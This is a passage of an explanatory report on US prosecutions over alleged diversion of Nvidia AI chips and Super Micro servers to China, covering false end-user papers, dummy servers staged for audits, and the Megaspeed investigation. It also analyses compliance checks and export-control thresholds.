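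If the exporter knew that the server would continue to China, the shipment was illegal from the start, but its papers would look the same as those for a legal shipment. An official who checked the product and destination against the license rules would find no error, and could discover the false statement only by learning who would really use the server. EconoTimes reported that shipments in one of the Los Angeles cases had paperwork that appeared valid when they left the United States. The Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026 that exports to both countries would need licenses, except those to buyers headquartered in the United States.

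According to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer in January 2024 for about $7.6 million. He and an associate allegedly had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that the servers contained GPUs that could not go to China without a license. An exporter using this route had to lie only about the destination, whereas Gong's workers allegedly hid the chips under false labels.

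Lui and his associates also allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming acceptable end users and destinations. Prosecutors have not named those manufacturers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of servers based on Super Micro's products and a single Dell model. That suggests a likely supplier but doesn't establish where the servers in the indictment came from.

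In March 2024, one of Lui's alleged associates emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Lui was indicted two and a half years later. Published accounts do not explain why the associate wrote to the official or whether Malaysia told the United States.

The buyer's identity is also uncertain. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official accuses Lui of selling the technology to "the Chinese government," but the allegations that MyNewsLA and Kovar reported mention only a buyer based in China.

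### The payments behind the shipments

ALX's export papers also named recipients in Singapore and Malaysia. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint* (2025) describes at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in those two countries. A freight forwarder named as the final destination is one of BIS's red flags, because such a firm has little use for AI chips itself.

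None of those recipients paid ALX for the goods. ALX instead received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. This is strong evidence that the declared recipients were not the real customers. The mismatch was hard to see at the time because export filings go to the government, while payments appear in the records of a bank, which may never learn what was shipped or where.

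Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded ALX shortly after the export controls began. Prosecutors allege that they exported controlled technology from October 2022 to July 2025. The complaint also alleges that ALX falsely labeled a shipment in December 2024. Days before the arrests, agents searched ALX's office and seized both owners' phones, which prosecutors say contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law. In August 2025, a judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang.

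Earthmade would have passed a test that compared the source of payments with the servers' stated destination, because two companies in Malaysia paid it more than $176 million between January and October 2024. A bank or manufacturer would have had to investigate the Malaysian companies to find a problem. Janford, like ALX, received its payments from China.

Earthmade was also much larger than the other companies. Its 27 servers cost an average of about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or around 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. That is almost four times as many chips as Hao Global probably got to China. The estimate is rough because the indictment also covers cheaper machines with gaming cards.

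### Gaming cards as controlled AI hardware

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Earthmade servers held A100s and H100s along with two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. Gamers buy these cards to draw detailed images quickly, but the cards contain the same kind of circuits for multiplying numbers as Nvidia's data center chips, and a dealer can install several of them in a server.

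Nvidia's top two gaming cards exceed the TPP limit of 4,800 that applies to chips not meant for data centers. The company advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090 and 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations for the RTX 5090. Both figures assume that the card can skip half the values, so the calculation has to halve them first:

RTX 4090: (1,321 ÷ 2) × 8 ≈ 5,280

RTX 5090: (3,352 ÷ 2) × 4 ≈ 6,700

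Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700. Exporting the full RTX 4090 to China requires a license or a license exception. To use the exception, the exporter must first notify BIS, which can then require a license. An exporter who declares Malaysia as the destination and sends the cards to China has not given that notice. Even with notice, the exception may not cover a server full of gaming cards, because it excludes products that exceed the main limits and are designed or marketed for data centers.

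Three RTX 4090s have about the same combined TPP as one H100. At their launch price of $1,599 each, they would cost roughly $4,800, compared with the $22,500 that Hsu paid for an H100, although the cards have often sold for much more and also need a server. Their low price relative to their computing power makes them attractive for running models of modest size, generating images and adapting existing models to new tasks.

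Gaming cards are much less suitable than data center chips for training the largest models. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32, while an H100 has 80. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would fit on two H100s but need at least six RTX 4090s. Those six cards would also have to exchange data over ordinary computer connections, because they lack the fast links that join H100s. TPP doesn't measure memory or links, so it overstates how well gaming cards can replace data center chips.

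Gaming cards are also harder to control because ordinary shops sell them one at a time to people who have no reason to explain why they want one, while an eight-GPU server usually comes through a business supplier. A buyer who collects cards from many shops may never place an order large enough to look strange.

It is unclear how many gaming cards Earthmade allegedly shipped. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (Connor, 2026) also mentions both models in its headline. But the RTX 5090 did not go on sale until January 2025, and MyNewsLA and Kovar both date the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024. Either the indictment covers later conduct that those two reports left out, or it mentions the RTX 5090 in some other connection. The RTX 4090, on sale since October 2022, fits the dates.

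### The failed order for 750 servers

Suppliers appear to have stopped the chips before they left in only one of these four cases, that of Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) alleges that the men began working together in May 2023 and that in October English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that would have needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there.

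In January 2024 he paid the manufacturer more than $20 million, about 12 percent of the price. That month he also emailed the manufacturer about an upcoming compliance review and asked it to include Zheng and Kelly. The manufacturer noticed that Zheng's company was in China and replied that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. It added that US companies could not sell to businesses headquartered in China.

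The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale never went through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed another certificate. That deal also failed, though the Justice Department does not explain why.

The department calls the suppliers "Company-1" and "Company-2." *'Do Not Mention China'* (Lucas, 2026) identified them as Super Micro and Nvidia and reported that, according to the complaint, both had alerted law enforcement. Nvidia told Lucas that the case showed its "due diligence process works well."

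Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the evidence largely supports it for this order. Nvidia checked English's story independently by trying to find the customer in Thailand. The certificates could not verify his story because he signed each order's certificate himself.

Super Micro's part is less reassuring. It noticed an important warning sign only after English exposed Zheng's involvement by asking to add him to the emails. By then it had accepted the order three months earlier, and the compliance review had not yet taken place. A more careful buyer might have kept Zheng's involvement hidden, and then everything would have depended on the check in Thailand.

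The Thai order was also easier to catch than a domestic sale because the named customer was foreign. The suppliers knew from the start that the servers would leave the country, so they had to consider whether the export needed a license. Raymond's company sold to a buyer in Florida, and a supplier selling to a domestic buyer has no general duty to ask about export. The size of the Thai order probably helped too, because few unknown companies spend $170 million on servers.

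The men kept trying after their first order collapsed, according to messages that prosecutors have released. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message looking for companies to serve as a "pass through partner for customers in China." Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. When Kelly said others already knew, Zheng assured him that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them. Those messages are now central to the case because a conspiracy charge does not require that the servers ever shipped.

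CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case Linked To Supermicro Servers* reported that Kelly and English appeared to be executives at companies that sell IT systems. If so, they may have known what a supplier would expect to see. When Kelly relayed a request for details about English's company, including its customers and revenue, English allegedly replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

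### The delay before charges

Rajaraman and colleagues, who propose verifying chips' locations by radio, point out that investigators in the ALX and Earthmade cases had to reconstruct the shipments from records months or years later. Detection can come well before a charge, however. Agents intervened in two of Janford's exports before the arrests, and Nvidia and Super Micro had become suspicious of English's order about two years before prosecutors charged anyone.

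The delay mattered most in the ALX case, because the alleged exports continued until the month before the arrests. Earthmade's exports had reportedly ended by 2024, so a faster indictment in 2025 would have punished the owner sooner but would not have kept any more servers out of China. Prosecutions rarely recover chips that have already reached China, and an AI chip can remain useful for years.

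### The excluded evidence and the dispute in Houston

EconoTimes's survey of the five prosecutions, which have 14 defendants in total, mentions "one decision excluding key evidence". It does not identify the court, the defendant or the evidence, so it is unclear which case the ruling affects or how. Such a ruling keeps the evidence from the jury without dismissing the charges, and prosecutors can usually appeal it before trial.

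Prosecutors can often use records held by carriers, banks and government agencies to prove that a shipment took place. Proving that a defendant knew where the goods were going is harder, and in the ALX and Zheng cases much of that proof comes from private messages. Without those messages, prosecutors might be able to show that an export was illegal but not that it was willful, as a criminal conviction requires.

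In a separate dispute in Houston over documents the defense wanted, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to hand over internal White House material about President Trump's decision to allow some chip sales to China. The case is almost certainly the one against Gong and Yuan, who had been awaiting trial there. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* reported that the order effectively treated the president as part of the prosecution team. Liz Cannon, a former Justice Department supervisor of export control cases, suggested that prosecutors might call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that Trump's comments had not changed the rules at the time.

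Hoyt reversed himself on June 15, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), he decided that the department had met its obligations without producing the private communications. The same order delayed the trial.

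## Super Micro: accused insiders and staged inspections

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, of conspiring to send the company's servers to China. Liaw was a board member and the senior vice president for business development. Prosecutors allege that he and two associates arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers and pose as their user. Unlike Hsu, who lied to Lenovo from outside the company, two of the people accused of misleading Super Micro's compliance staff were managers there.

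One of the three, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, has pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

### The people charged

| Person | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president until March 2026 | Not guilty plea; due in court May 3, 2027 |
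| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | At large |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and contractor | Guilty plea to four counts; sentencing September 8, 2027 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese businessman | Charged in an indictment unsealed December 8, 2026 |

The March indictment charged Liaw, Chang and Sun with conspiring to violate export control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the US government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five each. Prosecutors describe Chang as a general manager in the Taiwan office, while *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him a sales manager.

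Shao's name appeared nine months later in a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) reports that he allegedly helped finance server purchases for Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and its customers. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), he used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. The March indictment identifies the Southeast Asian buyer only as "Company-1." The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses the defendants of acting partly on Megaspeed's behalf, but that alone does not establish that Megaspeed is Company-1.

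### From US assembly to China

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) is the fullest official summary of the March indictment. It alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and told executives of Company-1 what to order. Company-1 then ordered the servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

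Unlike Lenovo's domestic sale to Hao Global, this sale was subject to export rules from the start because the servers left the United States before the buyer received them. But sales to much of Southeast Asia needed no license, so whether this one did depended largely on whether Company-1 was the real user. The summary does not name Company-1's country. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false documents identifying Company-1 as the real user to get the orders approved internally.

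If the allegations are true, the shipments were illegal despite the stops in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, because their final destination was China and nobody involved had a license to export them there.

The indictment names Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips. According to Nvidia's published figures, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H100's and 7.5 times the 4,800 limit.

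### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

News reports often merge two figures in the indictment. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, many of them assembled in the United States. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The department's summary of the indictment gives no total for diversion over the whole period. If prosecutors are right, the total is at least $510 million and probably a good deal more, since they chose those weeks as an example of a scheme that had grown "more brazen over time." International Business Times wrote of a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth. That figure may fairly describe what the defendants allegedly planned, because a conspiracy charge covers the agreement as well as the result, but it doesn't measure how much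 reached China.

The number of servers is even less certain. At the average price Earthmade allegedly paid, about $281,000, $510 million would buy roughly 1,800 servers, or 14,500 GPUs if each held eight. That would be more than six times as many GPUs in about three weeks as Hao Global probably got to China in total. Servers with B200s cost more, so the true number may be lower. In one version of the government's announcement, an FBI official speaks of "hundreds of servers," which would fit the $510 million only if each server cost more than half a million dollars. The version from the New York prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities."

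### The count of August 2025

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

In August 2025 the compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work. Even if every one of the 2,107 had been real, they would not have accounted for everything Company-1 bought:

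$2,500,000,000 ÷ 2,107 ≈ $1.19 million per server,

which is more than four times Earthmade's average. Company-1 may have bought some of its servers after August or kept others elsewhere.

Counting servers shows how many objects with the right shape and labels were in a room on a given day, but not whether they contain GPUs, are the machines the seller shipped or will still be there next month. Somebody has to switch the servers on to establish the first two points. A working server can report its components' serial numbers electronically, and the seller can compare these with its records.

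The auditors would not have had to switch on all 2,107. If they had picked servers at random and every one was a dummy, the first would have exposed the scheme. Suppose instead that only a tenth were dummies. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 would still be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

This works only if the auditors choose the machines themselves and the customer has the electricity to run them. It also depends on honest auditors. *How prosecutors allege* reports that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. EconoTimes adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away and lodging with a buyer in Southeast Asia. It is unclear whether these allegations concern the same auditor. Either way, the count of 2,107 was weaker evidence than its precision made it seem.

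Even without a test, the fact that Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage should have raised questions. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts before cooling, as much as a sizable data center uses. At Earthmade's price, that many would be worth about $590 million, and over a five-year working life they would lose nearly $10 million in value every month. A real cloud company might store servers for a while if its data center was late, but it would be in a hurry to switch them on.

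The defendants allegedly helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data center space, so Super Micro's staff may have asked about this. A lease supplied by the buyer is weak proof of space. The landlord and the local electricity company can confirm it more reliably, provided that the seller contacts them directly.

### The Commerce Department inspection

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in a post-shipment verification, a government check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Some of the dummy servers shown in August were allegedly displayed again, which suggests that nobody at Super Micro had identified them as dummies since then.

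The government has published stills from surveillance cameras that it says show Sun and another broker preparing the dummies. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and reports that the two brokers used a hair dryer to swap the serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

An officer has advantages over a company auditor. Super Micro's sales managers could not choose the officer or overrule the result, and anyone who lies to a federal official risks prosecution. But preparations the day before imply that Company-1 knew the visit was coming. The officer also relied on Company-1 for warehouse access and explanations. Checking stickers against a list of serial numbers would have established little, since Sun had allegedly changed the stickers.

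It is less clear that this check failed the way the August count did. The Justice Department calls the staging "an attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say in its summary whether the officer believed it. The indictment followed three months later. Investigators may already have been suspicious, or they may have got their lead from the visit.

Neither check could have kept the spring shipments out of China, because those servers had allegedly left months before. But an accurate result in August could have stopped further sales to Company-1, and it would have brought the case to the government's attention four months sooner.

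### Sales and compliance inside a seller

Companies commonly pay sales staff partly according to the revenue they bring in. Compliance staff earn nothing from a completed sale, and doing their job well often delays or loses an order. They also know much less about the customer than the salesperson, who has met its executives and passes on its documents. Compliance staff may therefore have to decide whether an order is safe using only what the salesperson chooses to show them.

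Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants had acted "all to drive sales and generate revenues." The published summaries do not describe how Super Micro paid Liaw or Chang, or whether either otherwise made money from these orders, so their personal motives have yet to be established at trial. Super Micro reported sales of about $5.8 billion for April to June 2025. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of that quarter would be almost 9 percent of the total.

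Super Micro remained under pressure to grow. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Charles Liang, the chief executive, had told investors that revenue could reach $40 billion in the fiscal year and had called the target "conservative." An ambitious target is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it makes it harder for a compliance officer to delay sales to a customer who spends billions.

Super Micro's handling of the Thai order suggests that how closely staff check a sale may depend heavily on who is behind it. When staff questioned English's list of names in January 2024, he was an outsider from an unfamiliar company. At roughly the same time, Company-1 allegedly had the backing of a Super Micro founder who sat on the board. Staff who would question a stranger's paperwork may hesitate to question a director's, and a director can also press them for an answer in a way a customer can't.

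One common remedy is to have the compliance chief report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for sales. Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that a new compliance officer would report to both its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board, according to EconoTimes. At Super Micro, reporting to the board would have helped only if it bypassed Liaw, for example if the compliance chief reported only to the independent directors. The compliance staff would still have depended on Chang's office for access to the customer. Sending auditors whom the sales side has not chosen and barring sales staff from lifting holds would address the alleged conduct more directly, and both measures would cost little compared with a $2.5 billion account.

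The financial incentive explains the temptation better than it explains why the checks failed. The compliance team placed holds and sent auditors despite the money at stake. If the allegations are true, its checks failed mainly because managers who could interfere with them chose to deceive the team.

### Super Micro's reply

Super Micro says the accused deceived the company too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that when the indictment became public, the company placed Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Super Micro said the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. Liang wrote in a letter that he was "deeply saddened and shocked." Liaw resigned from the board, and in April the independent directors, working with outside lawyers and consultants, opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the company's wider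 trade compliance program.

By August the company had fired several employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior leader throughout the period in the indictment. The dismissals suggest that the inquiry found fault with people beyond the two managers whom prosecutors charged, though the company has not accused those employees of smuggling.

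After the superseding indictment, Super Micro said it no longer had any ties to the three men charged in March. It added that it had long since barred dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026). If Shao's companies hid who the orders were for, as prosecutors allege, the ban would have had little effect on them.

The prosecutors' account partly supports Super Micro, since it describes the compliance team as a target of the deception. The company's legal position is harder to judge. Under the BIS guidance, executives' ignorance is no defense, and US law can also hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do in their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. Sales that brought in $2.5 billion would seem to meet that test. But prosecutors can choose whether to charge a company, and they often weigh its cooperation. Fortune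 (2026) reported in March that Super Micro had broken export control rules before.

### Sun's plea and the case against Liaw

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, to four counts, one more than the March indictment contained. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12, but Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, had already found the plea in the court docket on October 9.

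The plea establishes that Sun knowingly joined a conspiracy to send servers to China illegally, but not who else took part. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but the other could be a broker or an executive of Company-1 rather than Liaw. Published accounts do not set out exactly which facts Sun admitted, so the plea cannot be taken to confirm every statement in the indictment.

Sun's testimony may matter more than his plea. The agreement requires him to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will not sentence him until September 2027. He remains under home detention in New York, and two of his bank accounts in Taiwan are frozen. To convict Liaw, prosecutors have to prove that he knew where the servers were going. They say the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss quantities, delivery sites in China and how to conceal the scheme. Sun could explain what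 those messages meant, though Liaw's lawyers will no doubt point out that Sun has a strong reason to please the government.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he is due in court on May 3, 2027. AFP describes him as awaiting trial, so this is probably the trial date, though the new charges could delay it. Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so he may never face an American jury.

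The Washington Times suggested that the administration's decision to allow some H200 sales to China could make the case difficult to prosecute. That argument is even weaker here than in Hsu's case, because the new policy does not cover the B200. Staging dummy servers for a federal inspector would also be hard to explain under either the old policy or the new one.

### The Keelung case in Taiwan

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a separate case over Super Micro servers. They allege that 74 of 130 servers containing the B300, the successor to the B200, entered China, EconoTimes reported. At eight GPUs each, those 74 servers hold about 590 chips. EconoTimes does not report what happened to the other 56 servers.

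Reports disagree about whom the accused worked for. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) describes all nine as Nvidia employees, one of them a senior manager. That is almost certainly wrong. *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe involving its AI servers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July a Taiwanese court handling the investigation ordered the detention of two Super Micro employees and an executive of Albatron, a Taiwanese technology company. Super Micro acknowledged that the two were its employees. *Supermicro: We are cooperating with Taiwan, not under investigation* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had suspended them and said that any misconduct was theirs alone.

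China Economic Review also calls these the first charges against individuals for violating the chip controls, but Hsu had pleaded guilty ten months earlier, so its account deserves little weight. It is less certain who employed the other defendants, who number six if the three people detained in July are among the nine. Some may have worked for other companies.

No public evidence ties the Keelung defendants to Liaw, Chang or Sun. The Taiwanese case is much smaller, and it must rest on Taiwanese law because Keelung prosecutors cannot bring charges under the EAR. It also seems to concern later events, because Super Micro began shipping B300 servers in volume only in September 2025, a month after its compliance team counted the 2,107 machines in Company-1's storage.

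## Megaspeed and other buyers with Chinese ties outside China

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, bought its chips openly and imported them through its own subsidiaries, unlike most of the buyers in the earlier cases, who hid who they were or what they were shipping. Senators wrote in a November 2026 letter that it had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Customs records show large imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, where a buyer without a Chinese parent needed no US license at the time.

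US officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024. They want to know whether it sent chips on to China, and whether it is in practice a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration, Crypto News Navigator said in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Either would break US rules. Megaspeed denies any violation, and prosecutors have not announced charges against it. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without buying or moving them, which was generally legal until November 2026.

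### Origin and owners

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese video game company. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold the subsidiary about five months after the US controls took effect to Huang Le Ltd, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Its owner was Huang Le, who also goes by Alice Huang. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Other accounts describe it as a private gaming business, and Cotton may be mistaken.

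In June 2025 Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive, chair and one of its main controllers, according to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Megaspeed says she left that August. By October, Cotton had identified the chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean who lived in Shanghai, and had reported that most of the company's executives worked from China. A New York Times reporter who visited the Singapore office on a weekday found two employees there.

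The headquarters rule also covers Chinese companies' operations abroad. If Megaspeed's managers ran it from Shanghai, every controlled chip it received needed a license, even if the chip never left Malaysia. Prosecutors would then have to prove where the company's headquarters was and that exporters knew it, but they would not have to trace any chips to China. When the Times published its investigation, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

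### What Megaspeed bought, and from whom

Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The average value was about $33,800 a chip, well above the $22,900 that Hsu agreed to pay, as one would expect for newer products. Megaspeed imported roughly 60 times as many chips as Hao Global probably got to China.

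The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* examined trade records for the first $2 billion or so of purchases and found that most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company rather than directly from Nvidia. Washington had already sanctioned the Chinese company for supplying technology to the Chinese military. Cotton identified it as Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. Inspur's US arm, Aivres, builds servers around Nvidia's chips, much as Super Micro does.

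Aivres, which has a Chinese parent, bought American chips in the United States and sold them to a Southeast Asian company with Chinese origins. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, but neither that listing nor the headquarters rule prevented Nvidia from supplying Aivres inside the United States.

Some of Megaspeed's purchases may have involved Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case acted partly on Megaspeed's behalf, and that one of them, Shuwei Shao, helped finance Megaspeed's servers. These allegations are the most direct link between the company and any criminal case.

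### Where the chips went and who used them

The New York Times found that the Malaysian and Indonesian data centers holding Megaspeed's chips seemed to be serving Chinese customers remotely. The paper noted that renting out computing power this way was not necessarily illegal. A customer in Shanghai could send data to Malaysia over a network, have the chips there process it and receive the result without any chip crossing a border.

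Bloomberg raised a more serious doubt in December 2025, when it reported that Megaspeed had imported far more hardware than seemed to be running in its known data centers. Cotton's letter mentions a Malaysian data center where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. A buyer might leave chips boxed because it plans to ship them elsewhere, or because the building has no power yet. Likewise, the chips missing from Megaspeed's known data centers could be in warehouses, in data centers that reporters did not find, or in China.

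Megaspeed responded to Bloomberg on December 23, 2025, saying that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the statement. Both governments have since kept investigating or acted against the company, so their inspections can hardly have cleared it. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs. The inventory could resolve much of the dispute if the firm reads the serial numbers electronically and publishes the result.

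### The investigations in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's police and customs service opened their investigation in February 2025, four months before they learned of the American one. They suspected that false declarations had been made when servers were bought. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it can prosecute a buyer for lying to a supplier but not for sending a chip to China.

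To prove such a lie, the police needed records from the suppliers and from the places where the servers ended up. The Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Super Micro gave "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and FBI since September 2025 brought little help. Super Micro has said it is cooperating with investigators over the New York indictment, but the ministry's complaint suggests that this cooperation did not extend to investigators in Singapore.

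In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned the passport they had held for eight months and barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on November 24, 2026 that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

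The American account of the case comes mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on November 17. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

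A letter from senators gives a less favorable account of that handover, citing a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry stopped after Nvidia's representatives contacted officials there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The joint statement was meant to correct inaccurate reporting, but Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that the departments did not specify which reports they meant. Handing a criminal matter to the Justice Department is normal, so the transfer is weak evidence of interference. It is harder to tell from outside why 17 months then passed without a charge against Megaspeed.

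BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List in a rule filed on November 23, 2026. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not claim in the rule that any diversion took place, and the government needs much less evidence for a listing than for a conviction. The seven companies now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, including spare parts, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule does not remove chips already in the companies' data centers.

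### Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed

Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg obtained show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, a top Blackwell product, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

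Those chips cost about $44,900 each, so they were complete high-end chips rather than spares. Both claims can be true if the chips came from a server maker that had bought them from Nvidia earlier, or that Nvidia had not told to stop supplying Megaspeed. But a ban on only Nvidia's own shipments has little effect when the customer gets most of its chips through partners. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner a year later.

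Nvidia's records of the partner sales were also incomplete. Bloomberg found that Nvidia undercounted by 50,000 when it told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. The shortfall equals more than a third of all the chips in the customs data. Nvidia also told the US government that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

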